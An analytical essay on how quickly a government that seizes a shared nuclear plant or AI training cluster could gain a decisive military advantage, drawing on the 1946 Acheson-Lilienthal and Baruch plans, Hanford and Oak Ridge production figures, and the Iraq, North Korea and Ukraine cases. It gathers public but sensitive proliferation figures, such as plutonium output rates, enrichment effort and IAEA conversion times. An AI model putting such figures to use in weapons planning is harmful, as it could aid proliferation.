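# How quickly a seized AI cluster or nuclear plant could give a decisive advantage

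## The 1946 plan and its allowance of "a year or more"

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was an American proposal of March 1946 to place the dangerous parts of atomic energy under one international agency. The agency would have owned uranium mines, reactors and plants for making bomb material in many countries, and any of those countries could have used troops to seize the sites on its territory. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report accepted that risk. It estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to matter in a war, and that other countries could use that time to respond.

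The same interval matters for any plan to share large AI facilities between countries. A host state, the country where a shared facility stands, could seize a cluster of many thousands of AI chips. The interval is the time other governments would then have before the cluster gave the host a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that lets it impose its will on rivals who cannot effectively resist or retaliate. Nobody has ever seized an international AI cluster, so the evidence is indirect, ranging from bomb-production arithmetic to tests of AI models. The 1946 plan comes first because it gives a figure for the interval and lists what that figure depended on.

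### The board and its Authority

In January 1946 the United Nations was setting up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, needed a position to take there. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, that included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power agency), chaired the board, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives, Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They toured the bomb project's sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked for a little over seven weeks and finished on March 16. The board followed Oppenheimer's lead on the central recommendation, according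 to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history page.

A bomb needs fissile material, which is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. (Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight.) Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, and the huge separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, concentrated it. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists then extracted. A country would build many of the same installations for atomic power as for bombs.

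For that reason Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected the remedy most people had in mind, a treaty that left the plants in national hands and sent inspectors to check them. A single diffusion plant, one type of uranium separation plant, would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have had to judge what the operators intended, because the equipment alone would prove nothing.

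The consultants' report, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own whatever was dangerous. The Authority would mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the refineries and stocks, and build and run the reactors and separation plants, including Hanford and Oak Ridge. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could operate research reactors and some power reactors under license, with fuel leased from the Authority. Any national uranium mine or bomb-material plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to guess at a government's motives.

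Barnard and colleagues had set six requirements for an acceptable plan, one of which was that danger signals come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action. International ownership largely met this requirement for secret cheating, but it also created a new danger by putting working plants inside countries that might one day want to seize them.

### The seizure passage

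The consultants did not expect the Authority to hold a plant by force against the country around it. The chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on the Authority's organization says that some United Nations guard might be desirable, but that it "could be little more than a token". Instead, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations according to a strategic plan, so that if one country seized the facilities on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and need not be at a disadvantage.

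They then argued that a seizure would give "no immediate tactical advantage" and would be "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal". They also argued that it would leave other nations substantial time for defense, because "a year or more would be required after seizure" before the seizing country could produce atomic weapons "in quantities sufficient to have an important influence on the outcome of war".

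The plan's figure is "a year or more." The same documents give longer figures for other situations. The consultants allowed two or three years for a government that diverted fuel from a licensed power reactor and had to purify it before making a small number of bombs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, spoke of several years for a country that started from nothing, with no plant to seize.

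The estimate of "a year or more" also covers the time needed to make enough weapons to influence a war, so a first bomb could come earlier. The consultants gave no calculation for the figure, and their introduction says that security rules had kept some of the facts out of the text. A reader in 1946 therefore had little to rely on except the consultants' authority.

The 1946 plan stated the conditions on which its allowance of "a year or more" rested. One was that stockpiles of bomb-ready material stay as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed. A government that seizes a reactor along with a store of finished plutonium can skip production and go straight to building weapons, so larger stockpiles shorten the delay.

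Another condition was denaturing, or mixing fissile material with another isotope so that it cannot readily be used in a bomb. Isotopes of one element react in the same way, so chemistry cannot separate them. The host would need a separation plant, smaller than Oak Ridge but still difficult to build. The consultants wanted stocks denatured, or kept at low concentration, as far as practicable. Denaturing was the least secure part of the estimate. Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists cautioned in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release on the plan, that it could not guarantee a year's delay if separation plants might already exist.

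The consultants also asked for production plants designed to be "as little dangerous as possible". They gave few particulars, but their description of licensed power reactors suggests what they meant. Such a reactor should have no place where an operator could insert uranium or thorium to breed new bomb material, and its iron or lead structure should not be removable.

"A year or more" was therefore an estimate for a plant whose owners had spent years making sure that seizing it would bring little advantage. It would not have applied to Hanford in 1946, which supplied American bomb plants that were already working.

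### What other countries were supposed to do

The final section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on the transition to international control, describes the response to a seizure more bluntly. A seizure would clearly signal warlike intent and leave other nations free to take "counter-actions". With this warning, the United States could seize any plants within its reach and use the time "to prepare for atomic warfare". One seizure was thus expected to lead to others, with each major power taking the Authority's plants on its own soil and making bombs in them.

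As another possible answer, one member of the group that drafted the plan imagined a country, Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to expel the international staff and strip the denaturant from the fuel. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other members of the Authority would fight a conventional war against him, and their aircraft would bomb the atomic plant first.

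"Counter-seizure" can mean retaking, disabling or destroying the seized plant, or it can mean governments taking over the plants at home. The two have different deadlines. Governments that act against the seized plant have to finish before it has produced what the aggressor wants. Governments that take over plants at home will, if those plants match the stolen one, trail the aggressor by roughly the time they took to notice the seizure and decide to respond. They need only start soon enough that the aggressor's lead stays too small to exploit. Whether a lead of a few weeks or months is small enough depends on how much damage the first weapons can do.

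### Baruch's changes and the end of the plan

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen as American representative, thought that the consultants' plan would warn of a violation but included no means of punishing it. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was a warning device and argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch added penalties, although Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed them as unworkable in the politics of the day.

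In his speech of June 14, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch listed the seizure of any plant belonging to the Authority among five offenses that should bring penalties as immediate and certain as possible. He also proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in such cases. He told the Commission that debate could take too long, because an illegal seizure might yield a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if the country had prepared in secret.

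Baruch estimated 12 months to one bomb, while the consultants estimated a year or more to a militarily important number. Baruch remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. They differed more in what they thought would go wrong. The consultants worried about how fast the seized plant could produce, and arranged for it to produce slowly, whereas Baruch worried that the other governments would be slow to act. In private he put the warning at no more than three months to a year.

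The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and refused to give up the veto. Peter Kihss of the *New York Herald Tribune*, in a dispatch reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reported that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the main American principles on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. No Authority ever owned a reactor, so no host state ever tested the figure of a year or more.

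### The timing test

The disagreement between Baruch and the consultants comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. *Acquisition time* runs from the seizure to a capability large enough to change the outcome of a conflict. *Response time* is what other governments need to notice the seizure, decide what to do and carry it out. They are in time if

detection + decision + action < response window,

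where the *response window* is the period in which an answer still works. The window can be no longer than acquisition time and may be a good deal shorter. If Ruritania's soldiers truck the plutonium to a hidden workshop in the first week, bombing the reactor in the second month accomplishes little, even though the first bomb is still far off.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs twelve months to turn a seized plant into a useful arsenal and that the material stays where it is. Other governments see the troops arrive on the first day, argue for two months and take four more to assemble and launch an attack. The attack succeeds six months before the arsenal would have been ready. If the seizing government needed only three months, the same response would come three months too late.

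An open seizure takes almost no time to detect, which is what the consultants meant by a dramatic signal. Nearly all of the response time is therefore spent deciding and acting. Both steps depend on parliaments, alliances and armies, and neither reactor physics nor computer engineering speeds them up.

### Chips, training, weights and inference

Applying the test to AI requires a few terms. Modern AI systems run on specialized chips that perform vast numbers of simple additions and multiplications at once. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP used to make a system measures the size of the effort. Analysts often measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. One H100 performs on the order of a thousand trillion operations a second. A training cluster consists of thousands of such chips, linked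 closely enough to work on a single problem.

Developers train an AI model by starting with a large network of numbers set more or less at random, running huge amounts of text and other data through it, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. A large training run can occupy a cluster for weeks or months. The final numbers, called the *model weights*, are stored in an ordinary computer file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

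*Inference* means running the finished model for tasks such as answering a question, writing software or planning an experiment. Each task takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, and the same chips can usually handle both training and inference. A cluster big enough to train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it at once.

### Weights as a stockpile

A cluster without trained weights resembles a nuclear plant without a stockpile of plutonium. The government that seizes it must still find data, software and engineers and then train a model, much as the new owner of an empty reactor must irradiate uranium and extract the plutonium. If the cluster already holds the weights of an advanced model, it resembles a plant with a stockpile. The long production stage is over, and the government only has to put the model to use.

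Acquisition time therefore has two parts. For a nuclear plant, they are the time to produce fissile material and the time to make weapons from it. For an AI cluster, they are the time to train a model and the time to turn the model's work into military or political power, for example through cyberattacks, weapons research or building better AI. If the seized site already holds a stock of fissile material or a trained model, only the second part remains.

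The conditions of 1946 apply roughly to AI clusters. Keeping stocks small would mean keeping the weights of the best models off the cluster except when somebody is using them. Encrypting the weights and holding the keys in another country would provide some of the protection of denaturing, but the delay would be less predictable. Engineers can estimate how long a separation plant takes to build, whereas a thief might get a key in an afternoon or never. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a host that seizes a cluster in the middle of a run gets a partly trained model, somewhat like a reactor full of half-irradiated fuel.

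The comparison with nuclear plants fails in several ways, some of which help the host state and some of which help other governments. Unlike plutonium, model weights can be in several places at once. A host state can copy them to another site within hours of seizing a cluster, after which no raid on the cluster will get them back. Governments that mean to retake or destroy the facility may therefore lose part of their time to respond almost immediately. But partner governments could also hold identical weights from the start, which would preserve a balance at far lower cost than building matching reactors.

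On the other hand, a government with stolen weights still needs a large cluster to run many copies of the model, whereas one with enough plutonium no longer needs the reactor that made it. Destroying the seized cluster would therefore hurt the host even after it had copied the weights elsewhere, unless it had enough other chips.

A host state that seizes a cluster with no model weights on it could also skip training by loading weights from elsewhere. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and domestic companies may have models of their own. The seized cluster is then comparable to a nuclear plant without stocks in a country that already has plutonium of somewhat lower quality, and the time needed to train a model from scratch is an upper limit on the delay.

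Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and explained where they thought it was a poor guide. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and spread it through the economy. This weakens the idea that a violation would be unmistakable. The Authority was to own every dangerous plant on earth, so any other plant would prove a violation. But an international AI cluster would operate alongside thousands of lawful data centers, and its host might control many of them.

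Zaidi and Dafoe also pointed out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. They saw no obvious plateau like this for AI. The consultants of 1946 could speak of "quantities sufficient" to influence a war because two bombs had just helped end World War II. Nobody can yet say how many model copies, or what level of skill, would be enough to influence a war, and strategists disagree about what a decisive lead in AI would consist of.

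Governments might detect the seizure of a data center as quickly as that of a reactor, but they could well take longer to agree that it called for war. By 1946 the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the consultants could assume that the seizure of a reactor would alarm every government the same day. Zaidi and Dafoe judged the dangers of AI to be subtler and more dependent on theory, and warned that a future technology might cause no such visible harm before governments tried to control it.

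## Calculations of how fast a seized nuclear plant yields bombs

The United States has since released many of the production figures that were left out of the 1946 plan because they were secret, so anyone can now roughly check the plan's estimate of a "year or more". The result depends on how much bomb-ready material the host finds at the plant, how fast the plant makes more, and how much material goes into one bomb.

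### From reactor to bomb

Hanford-type reactors made plutonium from natural uranium. Workers sealed the metal in aluminum cans about 20 centimeters long, called slugs, and pushed them into tubes running through a large block of graphite. When uranium-235 atoms split, they release neutrons, some of which turn the more common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium. Every four to six weeks, the operators emptied and refilled about a quarter of the tubes, so a typical slug spent several months in the reactor.

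The slugs came out too radioactive to handle and were cooled under water, usually for weeks. In the summer of 1945, when the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos was waiting for plutonium, Hanford cut the cooling period to less than thirty days. The next stage was chemical separation, in which operators behind thick walls used remote controls to dissolve the slugs and extract the plutonium in a concrete building 800 feet long. The first of these buildings was designed to process one ton of uranium a day, yielding about 250 grams of plutonium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. Trucks took the resulting plutonium compound to Los Alamos. Chemists there reduced it to metal, and technicians shaped the metal into a core and fitted explosives around it.

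Hanford's first reactor, B Reactor, shows how long these steps took the first time. It started up on September 26, 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). The department's *Hanford Engineer Works* records that the first fuel slugs came out on Christmas Day and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos on February 2, 1945. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) uses monthly output reconstructed from declassified graphs to show that Los Alamos passed that amount at the end of May. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, followed on July 16.

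| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up to first irradiated slugs | September 26 to December 25, 1944 | 90 |
| Cooling, separation and delivery of the first batch | December 25 to February 2, 1945 | 39 |
| Accumulating enough plutonium for one bomb | February 2 to May 30 | 117 |
| Making the core, assembling and testing | May 30 to July 16 | 47 |

The total is 293 days, or a little under ten months. Problems with the reactor slowed the work. Within hours of start-up it lost power and then stopped, because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. It reached full power only in February, and could do so only because DuPont, the contractor, had built in some 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists originally asked for. But two more reactors had started by the end of February, so B Reactor did not make the Trinity plutonium alone.

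A government that seized an operating plant would skip the first two rows of the table and much of the third. It would find slugs at every stage of irradiation, cooling and separation, and the plant would keep producing plutonium as long as someone ran it.

### Bombs in three, six and twelve months

The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* gives a design power of 250 megawatts for B Reactor and the other two wartime reactors. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day requires splitting about a gram of uranium-235, and each atom split leads to slightly less than one new atom of plutonium. B Reactor should therefore have made somewhat under 250 grams of plutonium a day, close to what one separation plant could handle.

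The production record fits this estimate. The three reactors' combined plutonium output peaked at about 21.5 kilograms in November 1945, or about 240 grams a day per reactor. The average from August 1945 to February 1946 was about 180 grams a day per reactor. At those rates, one reactor produced enough plutonium for a Nagasaki bomb every 25 to 35 days. These figures are approximate because Wellerstein read the production data off a barely legible microfilm scan.

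The number of bombs' worth of material after a given time is then roughly

N = (S + r × (t − d)) / m,

where S is the finished material on hand at the seizure, r the rate of production, t the time since the seizure, d the delay before new material starts to emerge, and m the amount in one bomb. (Until t reaches d, the host has only S.) The table takes r as 5.5 to 7.5 kilograms a month and m as 6.2 kilograms, and assumes no stock at the start. For the newly fueled reactor it sets d at four months, about the time B Reactor took to deliver its first plutonium.

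| One Hanford reactor with its separation plant | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized while running, with fuel at every stage | 2–3 | 5–7 | 10–14 |
| Seized just after its first fueling | 0 | 1–2 | 7–9 |

These are quantities of plutonium, so the finished bombs would come some weeks later. But anyone seizing Hanford would take all three reactors, which together would have yielded about three times as much plutonium as one.

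The host would also need fresh uranium. The three reactors used about two thousand large pieces a month, and under the 1946 plan the Authority would have owned the mines. Without a new supply, the host could extract only the plutonium in the fuel it had captured. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* puts one reactor's load at 200 tons of uranium. At 250 grams of plutonium a ton, that comes to 50 kilograms, or eight bombs, even if the host kept running the reactor until all the fuel was ready.

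Hanford held only small stocks of finished plutonium, and the larger stockpile was at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Wellerstein describes a weekly truck convoy that took all the available plutonium there, a 36-hour journey. At the November 1945 peak, Hanford produced about 5 kilograms a week, so someone who captured the site just before the trucks left would have had slightly less than one bomb's worth.

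Whether these results support "a year or more" depends on how many bombs matter in a war, which is much less certain than the physics of the reactor. If two are enough, as they were against a Japan already close to defeat, a running reactor could supply the plutonium in about three months. But in September 1945 US Army Air Forces planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, for a possible war with the Soviet Union. One Hanford reactor would have needed about a decade to supply the plutonium for 123 bombs, and all three reactors three or four years. The consultants' year corresponds to roughly a dozen bombs from a single reactor.

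### Why the United States had so few bombs

Real arsenals grew more slowly than the supply of fissile material allowed. By the end of 1945, Hanford had separated about 102 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 16 Nagasaki-type cores. The Trinity test and the Nagasaki bombing had used two, leaving material for 14, but the stockpile held two bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. A year later, after two more explosions at Bikini Atoll, enough plutonium remained for about 39 cores, but the stockpile held nine bombs. By then Oak Ridge had also shipped more than a ton of highly enriched uranium.

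Peace partly explains the gap. Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, those who stayed worked on designs that would use less plutonium, and the government felt no need to turn every kilogram into a weapon at once. Even so, the United States had more experience building bombs than any other country, and early in 1947 it had none fully assembled. Counting kilograms of plutonium therefore gives only the maximum number of bombs a host could have by a certain date. A government that had just provoked every other power would work faster than the Americans did in 1946, though it might know less about building bombs.

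### Enrichment plants and the statement of April 1946

The other route to a bomb starts with an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Once the plant's product, a uranium compound, reaches weapons grade, it needs no reactor and no treatment of intensely radioactive fuel. The remaining steps are to convert it to metal, shape the metal and assemble the bomb.

Oak Ridge took until mid-July 1945 to ship the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. According to Wellerstein's figures, its output rose from about 50 grams a day in October 1944 to 340 grams a day in the early summer of 1945, and averaged 2.3 kilograms a day in 1946. At the 1946 rate, a government that seized the site in working order would have had enough uranium for three Hiroshima-type bombs after three months, six after six months and 13 after a year.

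These figures matter for denaturing, the plan's proposal to dilute bomb material with an isotope that chemistry cannot remove. In the spring of 1946 the public put more faith in the idea than the physicists thought safe, and Groves called together a group of scientists to correct the record. Two of the twelve who signed the resulting statement of April 9, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had also helped write the plan. Another signer, Manson Benedict, had led a division of the company that designed the Oak Ridge diffusion plant.

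According to the statement in the press release headed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a country without isotope separation plants would probably need one to three years to build them and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, it would need "some months". The signatories added that some denatured materials could still explode, though with much less effect.

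A host that seized one of the Authority's isotope separation plants would already have the plant that the longer estimate assumes it must build. In each country with such a plant, denaturing the uranium would have delayed a bomb by only months, when the consultants hoped for at least a year. Denaturing would have worked best in a country that had only reactors. The chemical plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel could not reverse denaturing.

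Plutonium raised a separate doubt. Its natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for long and tends to set off a crude bomb too early. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes, points out that some of the plan's advisers already knew of bomb designs that might overcome this problem, and that American tests in the late 1940s showed they worked. A host with good enough designers might therefore not have needed to remove the denaturant.

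An enrichment plant that would need a year to make a bomb's worth of uranium from natural uranium could do it in about three months from captured reactor fuel. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium takes about 193 units, if the plant discards waste containing 0.3 percent uranium-235. Making it from power-reactor fuel at 4.5 percent takes about 46 units, if the waste is at the natural level of 0.7 percent. Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, because the plant has to remove so much uranium-238 at that stage.

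### How the form of the material sets the interval

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. To decide how often to inspect, it uses a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 alone. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, which helps explain why the plutonium figure exceeds the 6.2 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

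The uranium figure is much lower than the amount used in the Hiroshima bomb, which had a wasteful design. Oak Ridge's 1946 output contained about 810 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 32 significant quantities but would have made only 13 bombs of the Hiroshima type. A better design can thus more than double the number of bombs a host gets from the same plant.

The IAEA also estimates *conversion time*, the time needed to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

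| Form of the material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their compounds, including unused mixed fuel and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months |

The longest of these times is more than thirty times the shortest. By comparison, monthly variation at Hanford changed the time per bomb by less than half, and tripling the number of reactors cuts the wait for new material to a third at best. The material the host finds on the day of the seizure therefore matters more than the size of the plant. This is also why disputes over Iraq and Iran have focused so much on how far their uranium was enriched.

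Judged against the table, the conditions attached to the 1946 figure seem well chosen. Small stocks keep a host out of the top two rows, and denaturing keeps its uranium in the bottom row. But the bottom row starts at three months, and the 1946 figure of "a year or more" is at or beyond its upper end.

The IAEA's times assume a government that already has all the necessary facilities, whose technicians have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that has built and tested every other part of the bomb. They exclude the time for transport to the workshop and final assembly. The table allows one to three weeks for the metal parts alone, while Los Alamos took 47 days to get from one bomb's worth of plutonium to the Trinity test.

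These short times could still apply to a seizure, because a government that plans one chooses the date. It can build the workshop, test the explosives and practice on ordinary uranium beforehand, without touching the Authority's material. Baruch likewise said that secret preparation could bring the first bomb in well under 12 months. A prepared host that captured separated plutonium could have metal parts within weeks, before most governments had agreed on a response.

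### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these calculations assume people who know how to make a bomb. Even the Manhattan Project's scientists lost time to surprises. In July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its plutonium gun, a design like the one used at Hiroshima, because reactor-made plutonium would have gone off too early in it, and the laboratory spent the next year on a harder design. Running a plant does not teach people how to make a bomb. Fewer than one in a hundred Hanford workers knew before Hiroshima that they were helping to make a nuclear weapon. Later governments have had a large public literature to learn from, so inexperience probably delays them less than it would have in 1946, though the length of the delay can't be worked out from production figures.

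The international staff might also wreck the plant before leaving. Hanford's separation buildings became so radioactive in use that nobody could enter to repair the machinery. Crane operators replaced parts from behind shielding, having rehearsed the work by remote control before the first fuel arrived. A new crew with broken equipment and no trained crane operators could lose months. They would also lose time if the old staff had destroyed records like Hanford's card index, which tracked the 70,000 slugs in each reactor. But soldiers who arrive without warning may prevent any sabotage, and the host's own citizens may hold many of the jobs. The plausible delay ranges from nothing to longer than the whole production process.

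These calculations also leave out delivery. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tons, and the United States dropped it from a specially modified B-29. The plane flew from an island base within reach of Japan, after months of bombing had worn down the air defenses. Few countries in 1946 had an aircraft that could carry such a load a long distance. A host with a dozen cores and no heavy bomber would have had to smuggle its bombs in by ship or truck, or wait until it had built bombers.

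## Cases of nuclear seizure, diversion and breakout

It is hard to tell from production figures how long engineers take in practice, or whether a government that could build a bomb will build one. Iraq, North Korea, Ukraine and Iran offer some evidence on both points. Each had on its soil fissile material or finished warheads that a treaty or another government was supposed to keep from it. None of them seized an international production plant like those in the 1946 plan, so each is only a partial comparison.

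Estimates for these countries often look contradictory because they measure different things. Some give the days until a government has enough material for one bomb, while others give the months until it has a working weapon that can reach a target. Building an arsenal of the kind considered in the 1946 plan takes even longer.

### Iraq's crash program, 1990–91

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its secret enrichment plants were still years from producing bomb material. But it had highly enriched uranium in the fuel of research reactors that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. IAEA inspectors checked this fuel under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In mid-August, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to take the fuel and build a bomb from it, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and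 Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* by the former inspector David Albright (1997). General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, gave the scientists six months.

A fuller text of Albright's study, on the website exportcontrols.info, puts the stock at 39.5 kilograms of uranium in 175 fuel elements, with an average enrichment of about 84 percent, or about 33 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so Iraq had enough for one bomb, with about 8 kilograms left over. Only about 14 kilograms of the uranium was in unused fuel. Another 12 kilograms had been in a reactor briefly, and the rest was highly radioactive.

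One team fitted out a shielded French-built laboratory at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium. It had tested the equipment without radioactive material and was ready to begin when the American-led coalition started bombing on January 17, 1991. By then workers had cut the aluminum ends off a single fuel element but had extracted no uranium. The bombing destroyed the laboratory.

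The team had planned to process one element a day, starting with the easiest. At that rate the whole stock would have taken almost six months, so extraction alone would have lasted until July. The unused and lightly used fuel would have been finished in early May, two months after Kamel's deadline. (An IAEA inspector thought the Iraqis could have dissolved the fuel faster, though the later purification might still have held them up.)

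A second team was to turn the extracted uranium into metal. It had mostly finished building and testing its equipment, but chose to make the metal in buttons of about 250 grams to limit the damage if a batch went wrong. A bomb would have needed around a hundred buttons. Melting so many small pieces together wastes a lot of uranium, and Albright thought this choice alone might have ruled out a second bomb.

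The centrifuge team was in the worst position. It was supposed to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium to 93 percent using 50 centrifuges, but only about 20 of its 50 rotors were good enough. Iraq had bought a machine to wind new rotors from carbon fiber, but it got only as far as Jordan, which would not break the United Nations embargo by sending it on. In December 1990 the team expected to start enriching in July 1991 and finish three to six months later. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, said the bomb designers began calculating how to manage with less enriched uranium.

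The designers had also not settled the design of the explosive lenses, which squeeze the uranium evenly from all sides, or of the initiator, which supplies the first neutrons. Inspectors later concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several thought that if it had solved all of these problems, it could have finished a device by the end of 1991, sixteen months after the order, or perhaps by the middle of that year, ten months after it. The IAEA, as quoted in NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, judged that by the end of 1991 Iraq could have had enough uranium for "a single low-yield nuclear device".

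Iraq would then have had a bomb but no good way to deliver it. The design was about 120 centimeters across, and the Al Hussein missile could only carry a warhead 70 to 80 centimeters across. A larger missile would not have been ready before 1993, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). An arsenal would have taken longer. Albright projected that, without the war, Iraq's own enrichment plants would have produced enough material for a first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

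The crash program was a secret diversion that foreign governments learned of only in August 1995, when Kamel defected and Iraq began handing over documents. Under the timing test, other countries acted in time, but only by accident, because the coalition bombed Tuwaitha without knowing that anyone there was about to extract bomb material.

### North Korea, 2002–06

North Korea broke with its inspectors openly, so its case more closely resembles a seizure. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon and left about 8,000 used fuel rods in a pond under IAEA seals. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly four to six bombs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. That December, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras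 and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on December 31.

North Korea already had a plant for separating plutonium, kept in working order during the freeze. Its engineers said afterward that they began processing the spent fuel rods in mid-January 2003 and finished by the end of June. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon in January 2004. He found the spent fuel pond empty, and his hosts handed him a glass jar of what appeared to be plutonium metal. Hecker could not confirm that they had processed every rod, but if their account is right, North Korea had separated enough plutonium for several bombs six months after the inspectors left.

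North Korea held its first test on October 9, 2006, more than three years after the separation reportedly ended. It had told China to expect about four kilotons, but the explosion yielded less than one, compared with about 20 at Nagasaki. A test in May 2009 yielded several kilotons.

Not all of the 45 months between the inspectors' departure and the test were engineering time. North Korea spent much of the period in talks with the United States and its neighbors, and it may have held back a finished device until a test suited it. It announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. Still, the disappointing yield suggests that its designers had difficulty, even though they had worked on the problem for many years before 2002.

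The supply of plutonium also limited how fast the arsenal could grow. North Korea restarted its reactor in February 2003, but the reactor made only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Nearly all the plutonium the country had by the end of 2003 came from the spent fuel in the pond, produced before the 1994 freeze.

### Ukraine's inherited warheads, 1991–94

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. The warheads were finished, and many were already mounted on missiles, but Ukraine could not fire them. When Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president that December, he passed the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia (Budjeryn and Sinovets 2018, *Denuclearization Again*).

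Ukraine's new government claimed the Soviet military property on its soil and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, at first announced that it intended to take operational control of the long-range nuclear weapons. It made no similar effort to keep the smaller battlefield weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Local officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region objected to the removal, but a former Ukrainian officer told RFE/RL that parts of the military were still directly linked to Moscow and that soldiers obeyed their commanders. A host state that wants to seize a facility needs the people who guard and run it to change sides, and in Ukraine some had not done so in time.

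The long-range weapons stayed longer. In May 1992 Ukraine signed a protocol promising to send them to Russia, but by late that year some members of parliament wanted to take operational control of them, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*. Senior Russian officers told *Time* that Ukraine was trying hard to break the launch codes on 1,650 warheads and would need six months to a year. They were most concerned about some 500 cruise missiles and bombs carried by aircraft.

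It is hard to know how much weight to give this estimate. Russia wanted the West to press Ukraine to disarm, so its officers had a reason to make the danger sound imminent, and no outsider tested the locks. Ukraine also faced obstacles besides the codes. Soviet designers had built the missiles to reach the United States, and much of Russia was too close for them to hit. Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers service the missiles, which the Russians said were deteriorating. It had a large missile factory but no plant for making or renewing warheads.

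Ukraine could in principle have ignored the codes, taken the warheads apart and built new bombs from the metal. The IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for converting metal would have applied only if Ukraine's designers had the other parts ready. A host state that captured encrypted model weights would be in a similar position, except that it could salvage nothing from them without the key.

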